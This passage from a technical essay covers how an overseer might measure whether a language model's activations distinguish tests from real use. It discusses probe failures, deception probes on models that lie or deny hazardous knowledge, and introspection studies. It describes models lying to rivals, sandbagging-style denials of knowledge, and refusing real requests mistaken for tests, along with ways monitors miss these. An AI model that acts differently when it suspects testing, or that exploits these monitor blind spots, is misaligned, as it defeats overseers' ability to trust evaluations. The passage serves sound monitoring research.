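Removing a component may have no effect because a backup takes over. If two components each carry the distinction and either is enough, removing them one at a time will make both look irrelevant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) deals with this by disabling the main components first, then testing which of the others have become important.

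The overseer may also have measured the wrong output. A model can give the same answer even when its preference for that answer weakens a lot, so it helps to record probabilities as well. Averages can also hide large effects on a few texts. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from BERT, again with the target words hidden, its accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

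Finally, the behaviour may be rare. If none of 300 answers change, the true rate of change could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. And if the model acts on the distinction only when a request offers an unusual opportunity, 300 ordinary requests may never trigger the behaviour.

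## Reading the numbers as evidence of what a model knows

The overseer's results support the claim that, on new sources similar to these 40, a linear probe trained on 1,600 labelled texts can usually distinguish tests from other texts and removes about 0.65 bits of uncertainty about which is which. The people deciding whether to release the model will probably want a plainer statement, such as "the model knows when we are testing it", but that claims more than the results support.

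That claim covers one reader, one concept and one kind of text. It carries over to stronger readers, since anything that can run a linear probe can do at least as well, but not to other kinds of text.

### What a low score leaves open

Suppose the probe had removed 0 bits. That is only a lower bound, so the activations might still hold the full bit.

Training more probes doesn't rule out that a model's activations distinguish tests from real use. Suppose the overseer trains 100 probes, records each one's yes-or-no answer for every text, and groups the texts that have the same 100 answers. If tests and real use are equally common in every group, the probes' answers, even combined, don't reduce the uncertainty about whether a text is a test. But the texts within a group still have different activations, so another probe could separate tests from real use and recover the full bit. This would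 still be possible after 10,000 probes because an activation has so many possible values.

A model is unlikely to store a concept this awkwardly by accident, so the failure of many different probes is some evidence that the model has no simple representation of the concept. The strength of that evidence depends on assumptions about how models store concepts. With hundreds of thousands of texts, the overseer can also use the sampling guarantee for V-information to show something narrower, that linear probes extract at most a certain amount of information about the concept.

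A probe can score far below chance while the information is still present, though such a score may look like stronger evidence that it is gone. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, tested this with a game in which the prompt states a secret bit. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either one.

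One Gemma-2-9B model, trained by rewarding this behaviour, lied to the rival every time. On the rival conversations, the ally-trained probe had an AUC of 0.006 at the last layer, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations. Reversing the first probe's score would give an AUC of 0.994, so the probe is still highly informative, but someone with only that probe might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may just read a copy of the bit from the prompt. The result therefore shows that the bit was still decodable, but not that the model believed it.

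### When two figures are comparable

A difference between two figures reflects the activations only if everything else in the calculation matches.

| What must match | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|
| Texts and labels | One set may simply be easier. |
| Entropy of the label | A 90-to-10 split allows at most 0.469 bits, and an even split allows 1 bit. |
| Predictive family | The overseer's activations give 0.65 bits with a linear probe and 0.80 with 64 hidden units. |
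| Number of training texts | The same layer gives 0.55 bits after 400 labels and 0.65 after 1,600. |
| Tuning | A layer for which someone tries 50 settings has an advantage over one for which they try a single setting. |

Two layers of one model are the easiest to compare, because the texts and labels are the same. The overseer should compare the losses text by text. Suppose the losses have a standard deviation of 0.8 bits at each layer and a correlation of 0.9 between layers. Over 800 independent texts, the difference between the averages has a 95% margin of error of 0.025 bits. Treating the two averages as unrelated would give a margin of 0.078 bits, so a real difference of 0.05 bits could go undetected.

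Activation width usually differs between models. If one model has 8,192 numbers per activation and another has 4,096, a linear probe on the first has twice as many weights and can overfit more easily. The overseer can project both models' activations onto the same number of directions, or tune each probe with equal effort and report the widths. If each model wrote its own texts, the texts differ too.

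Dividing by the entropy helps when comparing different concepts, but it isn't enough. A probe that removes 60% of the uncertainty about a text's language may be less interesting than one that removes 40% of the uncertainty about whether a claim is true, since word counts already reveal the language. The probe's gain over a text classifier is a better basis for comparison.

When comparing prompts, retraining the probe for each one can give very different results from using a single frozen probe. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of a system prompt without changing the model's weights. Probes retrained on each variant's ally conversations had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on conversations with rivals, while a single probe, trained on a reference prompt and then frozen, ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. On the variant with the largest gap, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986,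 although both were 100% accurate on held-out ally conversations. It is safer to report both results, because someone who saw only those from the retrained probes might think that the prompt had reversed the model's representation of the truth.

### Rare concepts and rare mistakes

A concept that applies to 1% of texts has an entropy of 0.081 bits, so a perfect detector scores 0.081 bits. If the entropy isn't reported with it, that score looks eight times worse than the score of the overseer's imperfect probe.

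A detector with the same error rates also removes less uncertainty when the concept is rare. The warning light from the first section was right on 90% of tests and 90% of other texts. It carried 0.531 bits when half the texts were tests. If only 1% of texts are tests, it carries 0.025 bits, or 31% of the entropy, and only one in twelve of the texts it flags is a test.

An overseer who moves a probe from balanced data to real traffic must also correct its probabilities. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If tests fall from half of all texts to 1%, the odds become 99 times lower, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of 0.083. A probe that kept giving 0.9 would still have a loss of 0.469 bits, while the entropy of the labels would be only 0.081 bits. Subtracting the loss from the entropy would give an information estimate of −0.388 bits, even though the probe separates the two classes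 as well as before.

An average can also hide a few serious mistakes. Suppose 8 of the overseer's 800 final texts test whether the model would help with a weapon, and the probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.01. Raising all eight probabilities to 1 would improve the average by only 0.066 bits, less than the 0.10-bit margin from the bootstrap over sources.

The overseer should therefore choose a threshold on the development set and report the errors on each side of it. A high AUC doesn't guarantee a useful threshold. In *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect language models, a fixed truth direction had a median AUC of 0.96 across 15 models. It detected a median of only 50% of positives at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 76% at a rate of 5%. If 100 of 10,000 texts were tests, a test monitor with a 50% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate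 would catch 50 tests and raise 99 false alarms.

Low false-positive rates are also hard to measure. The overseer's final set has 400 texts from real use, so a measured rate of 1% means four false alarms. Even if the texts were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.5%.

### How probes hold up on new kinds of text

Monitors mostly run on texts that differ from their training data. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reviews recent evaluations in which truth probes transferred weakly to new datasets and were sensitive to paraphrases and typos.

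A probe can score well on familiar statements and still get their negations backwards. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect from layer 4 onward. On negated versions of such statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, meaning they consistently rated true statements as false. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds. An overseer who tested only the original statements would have seen almost no difference between these two groups of layers.

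A probe can transfer poorly even when the model has a general representation of truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on, but transferred to only some honesty benchmarks. Probes trained on all the kinds together did well on every dataset, so a general direction existed that the narrower training data had not been enough to find. The study also found that lying to please a user was less aligned with other kinds of falsehood in chat models than in base models, so a probe that works before post-training may need retesting afterwards.

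Detecting lies about knowledge is especially hard. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four models. In one of its datasets, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that earlier checks showed it could answer. A standard deception probe at layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC of 0.12 on these lies. A probe trained the same way at the middle layer ranked these lies well against honest answers, but flagged none of them at the benchmark's threshold.

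Wording explains much of this. Of Llama's 139 lies in the dataset, 125 were denials of knowledge, so checking only whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues also tested directions they had built from role-play by subtracting the average activation for honest characters from the average for deceptive ones. When they kept only replies with the same sentence, "I do not know the answer.", their three main role-play directions did no better on Llama and Qwen than random directions could by chance.

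They then built a direction for knowledge itself by inserting the same denials after questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could, and subtracting one average activation from the other. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials clearly in two models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth. However, a text classifier could still tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time. Across the benchmark, none of the six detectors they compared caught as many as half of the lies at thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers.

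Evaluation-awareness probes can also reverse. For Nemotron3-49B, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* set the probe's threshold on two benchmarks and tested it on a third. When the probe's score was averaged over all the prompt's tokens, the AUC at middle and late layers was about 0.3, so the probe still partly separated the two kinds of text, but in the opposite order. The overseer should therefore keep at least one entire kind of test, such as simulated office tasks, out of training and report its result separately.

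### What "knows" would require

In machine learning, people often call any activation a representation. Philosophers usually reserve the term for a state that carries content the system can use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) asks what makes a vector represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Estimates in bits can't answer this question on their own, because if the cats in the data are exactly the cat-shaped things, the two labels are identical and get the same score.

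*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a model represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. The first criterion requires a probe with a low enough loss. To test the second, researchers reduce the information while leaving other properties alone, and check whether the model does its task worse.

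The third works in the opposite direction. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. If so, editing the activation to indicate a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. The overseer could do something similar when the model refuses real requests as if they were tests. If moving the activation toward "real use" makes the model answer normally, and random edits of the same size don't, the model had probably misclassified those requests as tests.

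In Harding's full definition, an edit must affect every successful probe that could plausibly resemble the way later layers read the activation. Researchers can train only a sample of these probes, so Harding treats representation as a matter of degree.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a particular task makes the concept less general. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, because a mostly inaccurate representation can still help a model succeed at some tasks. The first objection matters little to an overseer concerned with one behaviour, and the paper accepts that a task-specific definition can suit particular applications.

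Belief requires more. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four requirements for an internal state that marks statements as true or false, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it gives consistent answers for paraphrases, negations and combinations of statements.
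- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, as it would on a belief, in deciding what to output.

A probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence that it detects truth, because many other properties coincide with truth on any usable dataset, such as being true and easy to check online. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a dataset of common facts, and the accuracy of published probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. It is also hard to test whether a model uses a representation of truth, because a model whose goal is to inform and one whose goal is to deceive both benefit from true beliefs but act on them in opposite ways.

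For the overseer, the corresponding belief is "this is a test". The estimate of 0.65 bits is evidence about accuracy. Rewording the texts would test coherence, the office tasks would test uniformity, and editing activations would test use. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have no state that meets their requirements. If so, they think it would be much less helpful to speak of beliefs.

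There is a good case for claiming only that a linear probe can read the distinction. The example of the untrained network showed that the presence of information is far too weak a basis for claims about knowledge. An overseer who only needs a monitor loses nothing by limiting the claim this way, because the monitor works if the probe does. But an overseer who wants to know whether test results predict behaviour in real use needs more evidence than the probe provides, because that depends on what the model does with the distinction.

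### Comparing activations with what a model reports

A model's own reports might offer a way to check what it knows. Two studies from 2026 measured how much information these reports share with the model's internal states, and both show how much the details matter.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a vector for one of nine concepts, such as bread or truth, to the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked the model which concept they had injected. The text was the same for every concept, apart from the order of a shuffled list of options, so any information about the concept in the model's response must have come from the injection.

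The mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice was 0.61 bits, or 1.05 bits when the prompt included a document arguing that models can introspect. The highest value for any prompt was 1.66 bits, out of a possible 3.17 for nine equally common concepts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues calculated these values from the model's internal state, not its written answers. They applied the model's output stage to layer 62 of 64 and read off the probabilities of the possible answers. The information was lower in the final layers.

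The researchers also removed the "no injection" option before calculating the information. A model that gave that option 99% of the probability and the correct concept 1% would still score the full 3.17 bits, although almost every answer it wrote would deny the injection. When the researchers asked directly whether there had been an injection, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one. With the document, these probabilities were 39.9% and 0.8%.

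The 1.05 bits also average very different results. The model gave the correct answer a probability of 99.7% for programming and 95.6% for truth, but 0.4% for cats and 0.2% for bread. This probability averaged about 30% over the nine concepts. With that accuracy, Fano's inequality guarantees only about 0.18 bits, so much of the information came from consistent errors. A model that always named the next concept on a fixed list would score 3.17 bits even though every answer was wrong. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their results don't show that the model monitors its own states, since the injected vector's effects may simply persist.

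*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compared its probes' scores with what models wrote. Six models answered each of 1,000 prompts from one benchmark three times, and another language model rated how clearly each answer showed awareness of being tested, from 0 to 3. The probes separated tests from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. But the nearest-neighbour estimate of the mutual information between the probe's score and the judge's score was below 0.04 nats, or 0.058 bits, for every model and layer.

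That limit means different things for different models because the entropy of the judge's scores varied. It was about 0.34 bits for Olmo3-32B and only 0.02 bits for Nemotron3-49B. The entropy was low because at least 93.9% of each model's answers received a 0. For Nemotron3-49B, even a perfect prediction of the judge's scores would have provided less than 0.04 nats of information.

The study's random-direction baseline is more informative. For each model, the highest estimate for the probe was within about 0.006 nats of the highest for random directions, so the probe's direction was no better than a random one at predicting which answers would mention a test. The activations may still contain that information, because almost any direction gives each prompt its own score and so identifies the prompt, and some prompts may lead a model to mention tests more often than others.

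The judge may also be a poor measure of awareness. A second judge with looser instructions gave positive scores to 57% to 67% of answers from the post-trained Olmo models, compared with about 3% to 6% for the first. The mutual information between the two judges' scores was at most 0.04 nats. In most of the disagreements the researchers examined, the answer discussed an assigned role without mentioning a test.

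The direction had an effect despite its low mutual information. Pushing activations toward the "test" side raised the average judge score by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Mutual information depends on how much two things vary on their own. For example, a switch that stays on for years has no mutual information with its lamp during that time, even though flipping it would turn the lamp off.

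### A completed report

Suppose the overseer has also tested the probe at a threshold chosen on the development set, and on simulated office tasks that were not in the training data. The overseer has not yet edited any texts or activations. The report might then look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can a linear monitor tell tests from real use? |
| Activation | Last token, layer 30, chosen on the development set |
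| Concept | Where the text came from, which may differ from what the model takes it to be |
| Data | 3,200 texts from 40 sources: 1,600 for training, 800 for development, 800 for the final test, with no source in more than one set |
| Entropy of the label | 1 bit (even split) |
| Reader | Linear probe with 4,096 weights, with penalty and temperature chosen on the development set |
| Main result | 0.65 bits, or 65% of the entropy; 95% lower limit of 0.55 from a bootstrap over only ten sources |
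| Larger reader | 0.80 bits with 64 hidden units |
| Ease of learning | 784 bits to send 1,600 labels, compared with 1,600 without a probe |
| Baselines | Word counts 0.40 bits, fine-tuned text classifier 0.63, untrained copy of the model 0.30 |
| Known nuisance | Multiple-choice format alone gives 0.531 bits; sensitivity to edits not measured |
| Errors at the threshold | Catches 220 of 400 tests (55%) and flags 5 of 400 texts from real use (1.25%) |
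| If 1% of texts are tests | About 31% of flagged texts would be tests |
| New kind of text | 0.20 bits on simulated office tasks |
| Use by the model | Not tested |
| Supported claim | A linear probe can often tell tests from real use on sources like these, and training made the distinction easier to read. |
| Claims not supported | That the activations reveal more than the text, that the probe detects tests rather than their format, that the monitor works on office tasks, or that the model believes it is being tested or acts on this |
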